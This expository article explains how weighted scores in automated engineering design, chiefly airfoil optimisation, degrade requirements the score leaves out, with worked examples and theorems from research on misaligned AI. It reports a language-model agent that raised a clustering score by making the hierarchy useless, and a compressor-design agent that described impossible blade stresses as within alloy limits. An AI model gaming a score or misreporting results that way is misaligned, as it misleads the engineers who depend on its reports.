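# Over-optimising a weighted score in automated engineering design: how unscored requirements such as manufacturability and pitching moment are lost

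## How automated design works, and what a wing section must do

Automated engineering design, or design optimisation, uses a computer program to search for the version of a product that scores best on a numerical measure. Engineers apply it to wings, bridges, electrical circuits and chemical plants. The measure usually combines a few quantities that a simulation can compute, such as weight or drag, and rarely covers everything the finished product needs. Heavily optimising the measured quantities can worsen the unmeasured ones, which is an example of Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target). Over-optimisation means continuing the search past the point where improving the score starts to make the product worse.

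The cross-section of a wing is convenient to study because about two dozen numbers describe its shape, a computer can predict its lift and drag in milliseconds, and engineers can quantify much of what goes wrong.

### The design loop

In conventional design, an engineer draws a first version, analyses or tests it, and decides whether it is good enough. If it is not, the engineer changes it based on experience. In their textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning contrast this with an automated loop, which runs roughly as follows.

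1. The engineer picks the design variables, the numbers the program may change, and sets an upper and a lower bound on each. The variables have to be independent. For a rectangular wing they could be span and chord (length from front to back), or area and slenderness, but never all four, because any two fix the other two.
2. The engineer writes down an objective, a single number that ranks one design above another.
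3. The engineer adds constraints, conditions that a design must meet whatever its score.
4. A simulation takes one set of values for the variables and computes the objective and the constraints.
5. An optimiser, the search program proper, uses those results to choose the next set of values. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until no nearby design scores better, or until the computing budget runs out.

The bounds in the first step matter more than they seem to. Martins and Ning give the example of minimising a structure's weight with no lower bound on thickness. The optimiser makes the thickness negative, because that gives a negative weight.

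Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a collection of 103 aerodynamic test problems for comparing optimisers, write the whole task in one line:

$$\min_{x}\; J(u,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(u;x)=0,\quad g_i(u,x)\le 0,\quad h_j(u,x)=0$$

Here $x$ is the list of design variables and $u$ is the state of the air around the shape. The condition $R=0$ means that the air obeys the equations of fluid flow, and the simulation solves for a $u$ that satisfies it. $J$ is the objective. The functions $g_i$ and $h_j$ express the engineering constraints, such as a minimum thickness or a required amount of lift. To maximise a quantity, the engineer minimises its negative.

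In the conventional loop, an engineer looking at a drawing can notice that no machine in the workshop could cut the part, even if nobody wrote that requirement down. In the automated loop, the engineer has no such opportunity until the loop finishes. The loop compares designs only on $J$, $g_i$ and $h_j$, so a requirement absent from all of them doesn't affect which design it chooses. Martins and Ning therefore warn that automation often takes more expertise than the traditional process. They also expect the engineer to inspect the result and reformulate the problem, since a first formulation is unlikely to yield a practical design.

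### Optimisers

Gradient methods compute how much the objective would change for a small change in each variable, move the design in the direction of improvement, and repeat. The simplest way to find each rate of change is to change one variable slightly and rerun the simulation, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. The adjoint method, common in aerodynamics, finds all the rates together using an amount of computation that depends only weakly on the number of variables, but it works only if a program can differentiate the simulation.

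Evolutionary methods need only the scores. They keep a population of designs, discard the poor ones and produce new candidates by varying or recombining the good ones. Particle swarm methods are similar, but they move each candidate toward the best designs found so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all past scores and uses it to choose the most promising design to test next, which is useful when each test takes a lot of time or computation.

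The newest optimisers are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model works on a task over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on designing wings for flight near the speed of sound, with 38 design variables per wing. An agent could study existing wings, write its own analysis code and submit one wing at a time to a detailed flow simulation, which returned either a score or a type of failure. Each simulation took about 30 processor-core hours on average, so the agent was limited to 32. For quick screening, it could also make up to 4,096 calls to a surrogate, a fast approximate model that returned a result in about a second. After 32 simulations, the agent's wings were about as good as those from the strongest conventional optimisers, although the ag
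and the conventional optimisers started with different information and used different amounts of computation.

An agent can also take over work that comes before the loop starts, such as turning wishes into variables and measures, which a person does in the textbook account. The system in *Engineering.ai* (2025), a team of language-model agents, received a request in ordinary English for a light, efficient and quiet small-drone wing with a span of 200 mm, made of a named aluminium alloy. The lead agent turned the request into a search over standard wing sections, with thickness from 12% to 15% of the chord and camber, the curvature of the section, from 0% to 4%.

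### The airfoil

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing, cut from front to back. NASA's *Wing Geometry* gives the standard terms. The chord line is the straight line from the leading edge to the trailing edge, and its length is the chord. The mean camber line runs halfway between the upper and lower surfaces. Camber is the greatest distance between the mean camber line and the chord line, so a symmetric section has none. Thickness is the greatest distance between the upper and lower surfaces. Engineers usually give camber and thickness as percentages of the chord. The angle of attack is the angle between the chord line and the oncoming air.

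Lift is the part of the air's force at right angles to the flight path, and drag is the part along it. To compare wings of different sizes at different speeds, engineers divide both by air density, speed and area, which leaves the lift and drag coefficients $C_L$ and $C_D$:

$$L = C_L \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 A, \qquad D = C_D \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 A, \qquad \frac{L}{D} = \frac{C_L}{C_D}$$

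The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the usual measure of aerodynamic efficiency. For a glider, L/D equals the distance flown divided by the height lost, which NASA's *Lift to Drag Ratio* derives from the balance of forces. A glider with an L/D of 30 therefore flies 30 metres for each metre it sinks. A powered aircraft with a high L/D needs less thrust, burns less fuel and flies farther.

An airfoil's lift and drag coefficients both change with the angle of attack, so its L/D does too. A drag polar plots the drag coefficient against the lift coefficient over the whole range of angles. An operating point is one condition on the polar, such as steady cruise at a given speed and lift. Engineers call conditions other than the intended one off-design. Two airfoils can have equal drag at one operating point and very different polars on either side of it.

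The air also twists the section. The pitching moment $M$ measures this twisting effect, and its coefficient, for a slice of wing of unit width with chord $c$, is

$$C_m = \frac{M}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 c^2}$$

A negative pitching moment pushes the nose down. For low-speed airfoils, engineers usually measure the moment about a point one quarter of the chord behind the leading edge, where simple theory predicts that it does not change with the angle of attack. For the aircraft to hold its attitude, another part, normally the tail, must supply an opposite moment. This balance is called trim. According to Embry-Riddle's *Aerodynamics of Airfoil Sections*, the pressure difference between the upper and lower surfaces produces most of the lift and pitching moment, while friction along the surface accounts for a significant share of the drag. Changing the shape to redistribute pressure for efficiency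 will therefore tend to shift the pitching moment as well.

### What a wing section must do

Efficiency is one of many demands on a wing section. In the paper that introduced NeuralFoil, a fast program for predicting airflow around an airfoil, Sharpe and Hansman (2025) list nine considerations that drive the choice of section, and they describe the list as incomplete. If the score is only the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) at one operating point, most of the nine have no effect on it.

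| Design driver | What depends on it | Does the score register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drag across the operating range | Performance away from the design condition | In part, at the scored condition only |
| Pitching moment | Size of the tail, drag from trimming, the speed at which air loads twist the wing uncontrollably | No |
| Hinge moments and effectiveness of control surfaces | Design and weight of the actuators that move them | No |
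| Stall behaviour | Handling and safety | No, unless the scored condition lies close to the stall |
| Thickness at particular points | Room for fuel and for the spars that carry the load | No |
| Sensitivity to roughness and turbulence | Surface finish, cleanliness and manufacturing tolerances | No, if the simulation assumes one surface and one level of turbulence |
| Peak suction | The flight speed at which air over the wing first turns supersonic; in water, cavitation | No, unless the scored speed is high enough for the extra drag to appear |
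| Shock stability and buffet | Steady flight near the speed of sound | In part: a shock adds drag at the scored speed, but buffet may not show |
| Manufacturability | Whether the builder can make the shape, which may call for a flat underside, a surface without hollows or a limit on the trailing-edge angle | No |

Scoring the section at more speeds and angles would account for off-design drag and some of the stall behaviour, but not for the pitching moment or the room for a spar, because neither is a kind of lift or drag. Someone has to think of these requirements and include them as separate terms in the objective or as constraints.

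### A best-scoring section that nobody can use

Suppose an engineer asks for the highest L/D in cruise and gives the optimiser free control of the outline. The winning section tapers to a rear edge too thin to build and leaves no depth for a spar. It also carries so much of its lift toward the back that the tail cannot hold the nose up, so the pilot could not trim the aircraft even if the section were built exactly as designed.

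The optimiser worked as specified and returned the section with the highest L/D it could find. The fault was in the problem definition, which included no requirements for construction or trim.

Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed the wing section of *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft, by hand. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) then used an optimiser to reduce the section's drag at one fixed lift coefficient, with no limits on its geometry. The section grew very thin and soon became a shape that could not physically exist. Limits on thickness and on the edge angles prevented this, but Drela also had to hold the pitching moment constant, because the optimiser tended to make it strongly negative, which would make the wing's structure much heavier.

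A better optimiser would not have helped, because the problem statement determines which design scores best. The choice of optimiser affects how fast a search reaches that design, and sometimes whether it reaches it at all. Fazliani and colleagues ran a later and fuller version of the *Daedalus* problem with several different methods. Two gradient methods, a particle swarm and the team's own language-model optimiser, ShapeEvolve, all converged on the same section. Bayesian optimisation settled on a thicker section with more drag, and two general-purpose language-model optimisers never found one that met the constraints.

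That fuller version shows how much an engineer has to write down. As Sharpe and Hansman set it up, the objective is a weighted average of drag at six lift coefficients between 0.8 and 1.6, and the optimiser controls 18 shape variables as well as the angle of attack. The constraints require:

- a pitching moment coefficient no lower than −0.133 at any of the six operating points;
- a trailing-edge angle of at least 6.03°, so that a builder can make it;
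- a rounded leading edge;
- a thickness of at least 12.8% of the chord one third of the way back, for the main spar, and at least 1.4% near the rear, for a second one.

A gradient method, starting from a plain symmetric section, solved this in about seven seconds on a laptop, and the result was close to Drela's hand-made design in shape and drag. However, the optimised section had a slight hollow in its underside, about 15% of the way back from the leading edge, where Drela's was flatter. The skin of *Daedalus* was thin plastic film shrunk over ribs, and the film would have lifted away from the hollow and formed a bubble. None of the constraints covered the film, and Sharpe and Hansman concluded that an optimised airfoil is "only as good as the problem formulation that led to it".

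## What a weighted score commits the designer to

The objective in the *Daedalus* problem combined six values of one quantity, drag. Engineers often want unlike things at once, such as a high lift-to-drag ratio, a high maximum lift coefficient (which lets an aircraft fly slowly without stalling) and a small pitching moment. A common way to combine them into one objective is a weighted score, also called a combined utility:

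$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i\big(f_i(x)\big),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

In this formula, $f_i(x)$ is one measured quantity for design $x$, such as its L/D. The function $u_i$ converts it to a common scale, usually 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, on which higher is better. The weight $w_i$ sets how much that quantity counts. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for balancing several objectives, credits the method to Zadeh (1963).

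*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) describes the weighted sum as fully compensatory, meaning that a large enough gain on one quantity makes up for a loss on another. A designer who uses a weighted score therefore accepts particular trade-offs between the quantities, whether or not anyone has worked out what they are.

### Weights as exchange rates

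An invented example makes the prices visible. Airfoil A is more efficient, and airfoil B has a much weaker nose-down moment.

| | L/D | Maximum lift coefficient | Pitching moment coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil A | 200 | 1.6 | −0.27 |
| Airfoil B | 150 | 1.5 | −0.08 |

A designer can score L/D as a fraction of 200, maximum lift as a fraction of 1.6, and the moment as $1-|C_m|/0.3$, so that a section with no moment scores 1 and a section with $C_m = -0.3$ scores 0. Airfoil A then scores 1.00, 1.00 and 0.10 on the three quantities, and airfoil B scores 0.75, 0.94 and 0.73, so which airfoil has the higher total depends on the weights.

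| Weights (L/D, maximum lift, moment) | Airfoil A | Airfoil B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | A |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.45, 0.25, 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | B |

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two scaled quantities. To turn it into physical terms, suppose the moment grows and ask how much L/D has to rise to leave $U$ unchanged. With $w_1$ as the weight on L/D and $w_3$ as the weight on moment, the answer is

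$$\Delta\!\left(\frac{L}{D}\right)=\frac{w_3}{w_1}\cdot\frac{200}{0.3}\cdot\Delta|C_m|$$

With weights of 0.5 on L/D and 0.2 on pitching moment, an extra 0.01 of moment coefficient lowers the score as much as losing 2.7 points of L/D. With weights of 0.45 and 0.3, it lowers the score as much as losing 4.4 points. Airfoil B's moment coefficient is smaller by 0.19, which is equivalent to 51 points of L/D under the first weights and 84 under the second. Airfoil A leads by 50 points of L/D, and its small advantage in maximum lift is equivalent to about another 7, so A scores higher under the first weights and B under the second.

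The right weight for pitching moment depends on the aircraft, because a long tail can balance a strong nose-down moment more easily than a short one. A designer who sets the weight to 0.2 has made a judgement about this, perhaps without meaning to, and few people could say offhand why 0.2 is better than 0.3. If the other two weights stay in the ratio 5 to 3, the best-scoring design changes at a moment weight of about 0.22. Drela regarded the weights on different operating points as similarly arbitrary.

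Airfoil A wins with either of the first two sets of weights, but the scoring fails differently in each case. With a moment weight of 0.2, the score includes the moment, but A's advantage on the other two quantities outweighs it. The designer can see A's poor 0.10 for moment in the breakdown and raise the weight. A weight of zero in effect leaves the moment out, so the optimiser would accept any moment in return for the smallest gain in L/D. The breakdown then doesn't show the loss, and adjusting the other two weights can't help, because A is better on both of those quantities.

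### Scaling and double counting

The effect of a weight depends on how the quantity it multiplies is scaled. Suppose the designer scores the same two airfoils with the same weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but divides L/D by 250, perhaps because someone has seen a section reach that value. The L/D scores drop to 0.80 and 0.60, and airfoil B now wins by 0.73 to 0.72.

The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) describes two ways to set a scale. Local scaling gives 0 to the worst option under consideration and 100 to the best. Global scaling gives 0 and 100 to the worst and best levels likely to occur in problems of that general type. According to the manual, the choice should not affect the ranking. That is true only if the designer adjusts the weights to match. If the divisor for L/D goes from 200 to 250, for example, the weight on L/D has to rise by a quarter relative to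 the others. Designers can easily forget this in an automated search, which may also find designs well outside the range they had in mind.

The scale need not be a straight line. The manual gives the example of office space, where extra area adds much less value beyond about 250 square metres. Similarly, extra depth for a wing spar is worth little once the spar fits, but a straight-line scale keeps adding points for it.

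Double counting is another way to set a weight by accident. Suppose a designer scores lift, drag, L/D and pitching moment, and gives all four the same weight to be fair. L/D is lift divided by drag, so on a logarithmic scale the first three terms collapse into one:

$$\tfrac14\ln C_L-\tfrac14\ln C_D+\tfrac14\ln\frac{C_L}{C_D}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{C_L}{C_D}$$

Efficiency now has a weight of one half and the moment has a weight of one quarter. Other scales make the algebra less simple, but the score still counts any cut in drag twice.

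Two terms can rise and fall together without double counting. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and unmet medical need, which often go together. To test for double counting, the company imagines two compounds that differ only in the medical need they meet. If it prefers the one that meets the greater need, medical need adds something that commercial value missed. No such pair exists for L/D, because two sections with the same lift and drag have the same ratio. Scoring L/D as well therefore only gives more weight to lift and drag.

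### The case for a weighted score

Engineers know about these problems but have some reason to use weighted scores anyway. The formula is simple, and it changes smoothly with the quantities in it, which suits gradient methods. If every weight is positive, no other design can beat the winning one on one scored quantity without doing worse on another. The designs with this property form the Pareto front.

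Computing the whole Pareto front only postpones the choice. Frommann points out that picking one design takes a single objective or some equivalent statement of preference, and that a front with more than two criteria is hard to interpret. A team that picks a point by eye still trades one quantity against another, but doesn't record the rate. A written score makes the rate explicit, so a colleague can object that 2.7 points of L/D is too little to accept in exchange for 0.01 of pitching moment.

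A weighted score also ranks every candidate in one list. People who compare options informally tend to give too much weight to whatever is familiar or recent, and *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends explicit weights partly for that reason. It still presents the ranking as an aid to a decision that people have to make themselves.

### When adding is justified

Adding the scores assumes that improving one quantity is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's multi-attribute utility theory expresses this precisely as preferential independence. A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if a person ranks designs that differ only within the group the same way, whatever fixed values the rest take. If this holds for every group and there are at least three criteria, an additive score can reproduce the person's preferences, under some technical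 conditions. With only two criteria, the requirement is stricter. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, showed that the additive formula is a special case of more general ones.

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a house buyer whose preferences fail the condition. Extra floor space is worth having if the house is cheap enough that the buyer can still afford to hold parties, but otherwise it only means more cleaning. Because the value of floor space depends on the price of the house, no fixed number of points for it fits both cases.

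Health economists face the same difficulty when they value medical treatment. A weighted sum of extra years and quality of life would assign a positive score to excellent health that lasts no time at all. They instead calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying a length of time by a factor for the quality of life during it.

More L/D is worth having in a wing section as long as the tail can balance the section's pitching moment. Past that limit nobody can fly the aircraft, so another 50 points of L/D are worth nothing, but an additive score still counts them in full. Adding is therefore reasonable only when every design in the search would work, and a constraint is a better way to handle the trim limit.

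### Designs that no weights can reach

Even if the score covers everything the designer cares about, some good compromises can never win. Suppose three airfoils have these scaled scores:

| | Efficiency | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil P | 1 | 0 |
| Airfoil Q | 0 | 1 |
| Airfoil R | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Airfoil R is on the Pareto front because neither of the other two beats it on both efficiency and moment. With a weight of $w$ on efficiency and $1-w$ on moment, airfoil P scores $w$, Q scores $1-w$, and R scores 0.45 for any $w$. R may be the only one of the three that anyone would want to fly, but it always loses because either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5.

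*ParetoChat* calls the results of designs like R "unsupported". Das and Dennis (1997) examined this limitation of weighted sums in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, which engineers still cite for it. On a chart with one score on each axis, designs with equal $U$ lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising $U$ is equivalent to sliding this line outward until it touches the last available design. Where the front bulges outward, some slope will make the line touch any given point. Where a non-convex front caves inward, the line stops at the rim of the hollow, so no choice of weights selects the designs inside it.

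Frommann tested this on a front where lower is better for both quantities, $c_2 = 1-\tfrac12 c_1-\tfrac12 c_1^2$, using 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99. Every weight selected one end of the curve or the other, where one quantity is at its best and the other at its worst. Even with equal weights, the balanced design, which has 0.562 on both quantities, scores 0.562, while each end scores a better 0.5. As the weight passes 0.5, the choice jumps from one end to the other, so a designer who adjusts the weights to find a compromise sees only the two extremes.

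A different formula avoids the problem by scoring each design on its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. Airfoils P and Q each fall short by 1 on one quantity, and R falls short by 0.55 on both, so R ranks first when the quantities are weighted equally.

It is less certain how often real fronts have hollows. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, found them in structural design, where the literature often reports smooth, convex fronts. One example is a small truss, meant to be both light and stiff, that can have two, four or eight bars. Each layout has a continuous front. But as the volume of material shrinks, the best layout switches from eight bars to four and later switches again, and the combined front jumps at each switch. The study did not cover wing sections, but they might behave the same way if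 the best design switches from one family of shapes to another.

### Two recent scores

Ramos, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Aerodynamic and structural airfoil shape optimisation via Transfer Learning-enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to reshape airfoils by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program adjusted 18 shape parameters. Its reward joined L/D with maximum thickness, which served as a proxy for structural strength. Apart from a factor for the simulator's confidence, the program tried to increase

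$$\frac{L}{D}\cdot e^{-\sigma\,(t/t_0-1)^2}$$

where $t$ is the section's maximum thickness, $t_0$ is the thickness it started with and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a product, like the quality-adjusted life year, but its logarithm is a weighted sum of $\ln(L/D)$ and a thickness term, with $\sigma$ as the weight. At $\sigma=15$, a section whose thickness has changed by 12% loses about a fifth of its reward, and L/D has to rise by about 24% to make up for it.

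The team tried several strengths, each on between 1,897 and 1,982 airfoils.

| Penalty strength σ | Mean change in thickness | Median of the best L/D reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 241 |
| 2 | 22% | 201 |
| 15 | 12% | 180 |
| 100 | 5% | 176 |
| 1000 | 7% | 137 |

When the reward did not include thickness, the program changed it by nearly two thirds on average. A mild penalty removed most of that change and lowered L/D by about 40 points. These figures are for the section with the highest L/D in each run, which may not have had the highest reward, so selecting by L/D may explain some of the remaining change. For comparison, Ramos and colleagues gave a particle swarm a target thickness, and it held the thickness to within 0.7% on average, with a median L/D of 150.

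The reward covers one angle of attack at one speed. It has no term for pitching moment, maximum lift or ease of manufacture. Keeping the maximum thickness also does not guarantee enough depth where the spars go.

*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that designs compressor blades, the rotating blades that compress air in a jet engine or gas turbine. The reward is a weighted average of scores for mass flow, pressure ratio and efficiency, minus weighted penalties for violating constraints. Each score runs from 0 to 100 over the range found in the training data, so how much efficiency makes up for a given loss of pressure ratio depends partly on which blades that data includes. The language model sets the weights during the run, based on the design goals, the user's requests and the results so far.

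This saves the user from choosing weights, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If the weights change between two rounds, the trade-offs between objectives change too, and a blade that lost in the first round might have won under the second round's weights. A rising score could then mean better blades or merely different weights. The physical quantities don't have this ambiguity. In one test, a surrogate model estimated that the optimiser had raised efficiency by 1.61% and pressure ratio by 3.02% over the starting design.

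The three scored quantities do not include mechanical stress or surge margin, which is how far a compressor operates from the point where its flow breaks down. The system calculates both only after the search. In a demonstration, a user asked for a mass flow of 15.2 kg/s, a pressure ratio of 1.62 and an efficiency of 0.88, and the system narrowed ten designs to four.

| Design | Efficiency | Pressure ratio | Surge margin | Peak stress (GPa) |
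|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8789 | 1.607 | 2.90% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 0.8802 | 1.611 | 4.98% | 15.3 |
| 4 | 0.8736 | 1.588 | 3.72% | 3.95 |
| 9 | 0.8753 | 1.617 | 5.65% | 10.6 |

The system first labelled design 3 the best performer for its efficiency and closeness to the aerodynamic targets, although it had the highest stress of the four designs, nearly four times that of design 4. When the user asked for a comparison that also covered surge margin, the system recommended design 9. Four designs are too few to show that optimising for efficiency raised the stress. The stresses are also implausibly high, since typical blade alloys yield at around 1 GPa, so the calculation probably contains an error. If the stresses were correct, they would destroy all four blades, but in its recommendation the system described 10.6 GPa as within the limits of advanced compressor alloys.

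## Why a requirement left out of the score gets worse

The compressor-blade search described above had no term for mechanical stress. That omission alone would not push stress up rather than down, but in practice omitted quantities tend to get worse, for three reasons. The change that raises the score may also harm the omitted quantity (coupling). The score and the omitted quantity may depend on the same limited resource, such as material or thickness (competition). Or nothing may hold the omitted quantity in place, so it drifts (indifference).

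### Coupling

Let $U(x)$ be the score and $q(x)$ an omitted quantity, defined so that higher is better. The gradient $\nabla U$ lists how fast the score changes with each design variable. A simple gradient method moves the design by a small step $\varepsilon\nabla U$, and the omitted quantity then changes by about

$$\Delta q\approx\varepsilon\,\nabla U\cdot\nabla q=\varepsilon\sum_i\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i}$$

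The sum is the inner product of the two gradients. The step improves $q$ as a side effect if the sum is positive (the angle between the gradients is less than 90°) and makes $q$ worse if it is negative (the angle is greater than 90°).

Suppose one more unit of camber adds 3 to the score and takes 1 off $q$, while one more unit of thickness adds 1 to the score and 2 to $q$. The inner product of the two gradients is $3\times(-1)+1\times 2=-1$, so the optimiser's step lowers $q$, even though adding thickness alone would improve both the score and $q$. Some direction improves both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but an optimiser that uses only $U$ does not select for it.

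The sign also depends on the units of the design variables. If the engineer doubles the unit of thickness, its effects per unit become 2 and 4, and the inner product becomes $-3+8=5$. Thickness now accounts for a larger share of each step, and $q$ improves at first. The best-scoring design is the same in either set of units, so an initial improvement in $q$ doesn't guarantee that $q$ will be better in the final design.

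### Competition for a shared resource

Imagine a product with three parts and three units of material to divide among them. Each part is worth the square root of the material in it, so extra material helps less and less. The true value and the score are

$$V=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}+\sqrt{z},\qquad U=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y},\qquad x+y+z\le 3$$

The score omits the third part. The search starts with one unit of material unused.

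| Design (x, y, z) | Score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (1.25, 1.25, 0.5) | 2.24 | 2.94 |
| (1.45, 1.45, 0.1) | 2.41 | 2.72 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 2.45 | 2.45 |

At first the optimiser adds unused material to $x$ and $y$ and leaves $z$ unchanged, so $V$ rises by as much as $U$. The unused material runs out at (1, 1, 1), and any more has to come from $z$. Taking the first half of $z$ raises $U$ by 0.24 and lowers $V$ by only 0.06. Taking the last tenth of a unit raises $U$ by only 0.04 and lowers $V$ by more than 0.27.

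The conflict between $U$ and $z$ comes from the material limit. The gradient of $U$ has no $z$ component, so its inner product with the gradient of $z$ is zero everywhere. But once the limit binds, the design can move only along the plane $x+y+z=3$. At (1, 1, 1) the gradient of $U$ is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, and its component along the plane is $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,-\tfrac13)$. The last entry is negative, so $z$ falls as the optimiser raises $U$. An engineer who uses the inner product to look for conflicts therefore has to include the effect of any constraint the design has already reached.

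### Why early progress misleads

A team that built and tested every design up to (1, 1, 1) would find that the score tracked the product's value exactly, and would have good grounds to trust it. At the next step, the score would stop being trustworthy. Comparing only the first and last designs would not reveal the problem either, because $V$ ends at 2.45, slightly above its starting value of 2.41. To see the loss, the team would have to compare the last design with the one in the middle.

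*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of the shared resource spent on it, and this quantity explains the reversal. At the starting design the sensitivities of $x$ and $y$ are 0.71 and that of $z$ is 0.50, so a designer who could score only two parts was right to choose $x$ and $y$. At (1, 1, 1) all three are 0.50, and from then on a unit of resource gains the most value when spent on $z$. The paper proves that a score built from the most sensitive attributes raises true value near the starting point, provided the optimiser never wastes resources, but the proof does not cover designs further away.

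The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each possible behaviour of a program by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and any reward is a linear function over it, with one direction in which it rises fastest. If those directions for the proxy reward and the true reward are less than 90° apart, a search that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until it hits a face. It then has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face.

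Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 30,400 trials in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. In 19.3% of the trials, the true reward peaked and then fell as they optimised the proxy more strongly. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, whereas an engineer's score usually contains correct terms but leaves some out. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often engineering scores fail, though the geometry is the same.

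### Indifference

Sometimes changing the omitted quantity neither lowers the score nor frees any resource, so the optimisation doesn't favour a change in either direction. The quantity still tends to get worse, because an engineer's starting design usually has a sensible value for it and most other values are less sensible. Adding variables gives the design more ways to change without affecting the score. With $n$ variables, the designs that share a given score usually form a surface of $n-1$ dimensions. In the *Daedalus* problem, which has 18 shape variables, a section could change in 17 independent ways while a single smooth score stayed the same.

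*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary methods, gives two examples of designs with an unconstrained feature. In one, an evolved system of lenses performed twice as well as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. In the other, Marc Schoenauer tried to infer underground rock structure from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search returned chaotic piles of many-sided blocks, which an expert rejected as geologically absurd. Very different structures can produce similar echoes, so matching the echoes did little to keep the geology plausible.

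An engineer can tell indifference from the other two causes by putting the requirement back. Limiting the lens's thickness would barely reduce optical performance if the lens was thick only because nothing limited it, but would reduce performance a lot if the thickness was what made the system so good.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a case in which an unscored requirement, usability, seems to have conflicted with the score. A language-model agent was tuning a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of clusters, and its main score measured how coherent the clusters were. The agent found that it could raise the score by enlarging the codebook, the set of available clusters. The clusters became so fine that the deep levels of the hierarchy held single items, which made it useless. The team then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Over 15 runs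 and more than 150 iterations, no run met all three of the team's usability criteria at once, and the team concluded that the conflict was structural. Fifteen failures cannot prove that no solution exists, and the targets may have been too high. But if usability had fallen only because the score ignored it, the agent should have been able to restore it without giving up much coherence.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

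Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that competition can drive an omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. In the notation used here, with $V$ for true value and $U$ for the score, they assume the following.

- A design has $L$ attributes $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and each has a lower bound $b_i$.
- The feasible designs form a closed set, given by $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
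- $V$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- $U$ depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those.
- The optimiser moves the design along a continuous path on which every design is feasible.
- Optimisation is complete. Over time $U$ gets as close as one likes to its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has none, and it stays there if that is possible.

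Their first theorem is that if the path converges to some design, every omitted attribute in that design is at its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted attribute $k$ ended above its bound. Because $C$ is strictly increasing, lowering $k$ slightly would reduce $C$ and leave room to raise some scored attribute $j$. The new design would be feasible and score higher, so the search had not reached the best score.

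This theorem doesn't show that the final design is bad, since the lower bound might be perfectly acceptable. The second theorem covers the damage. It concerns the set of feasible designs worth at least $v$, and whether that set is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction makes a design either impossible or poor. The theorem states that these sets are compact for every $v$ if and only if the following holds: for any $v$, any score of the kind described and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a level $B$ such that, if $b_k$ is below $B$, complete optimisation brings $V$ down to $v$ or lower. (If $U$ only returns to near its maximum from time to time, $V$ may recover in between.)

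The proof of the forward direction starts with the set of feasible designs worth at least $v$. Because this set is compact, one of its designs has the highest score. Lowering omitted attribute $k$ in that design makes room to raise a scored attribute, provided the bound on $k$ is low enough. The resulting design scores higher than anything in the set. A complete search must therefore eventually pass the set's highest score, and the design it has then reached is worth less than $v$. For the converse, if the set is not compact for some $v$, some attribute can increase without limit while $V$ keeps returning to at least $v$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a score that such a path maximises, so optimising that score need not push $V$ permanently below $v$.

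The square-root example illustrates the first theorem, since $z$ falls to its lower bound of zero. The loss of value is modest because the third part's worth cannot fall below zero. If the third part were worth $\ln z$ instead, $V$ would fall without limit as $z$ approached zero.

### Testing the assumptions on real designs

The assumption about $C$ means that any sacrifice of one attribute allows more of another. This is often true of a wing section's thickness. When Ramos and colleagues left thickness out of their reward, the program changed it far more and reached a much higher L/D than it did with a thickness penalty. But a rough surface or a wavy trailing edge generally does not improve efficiency, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either.

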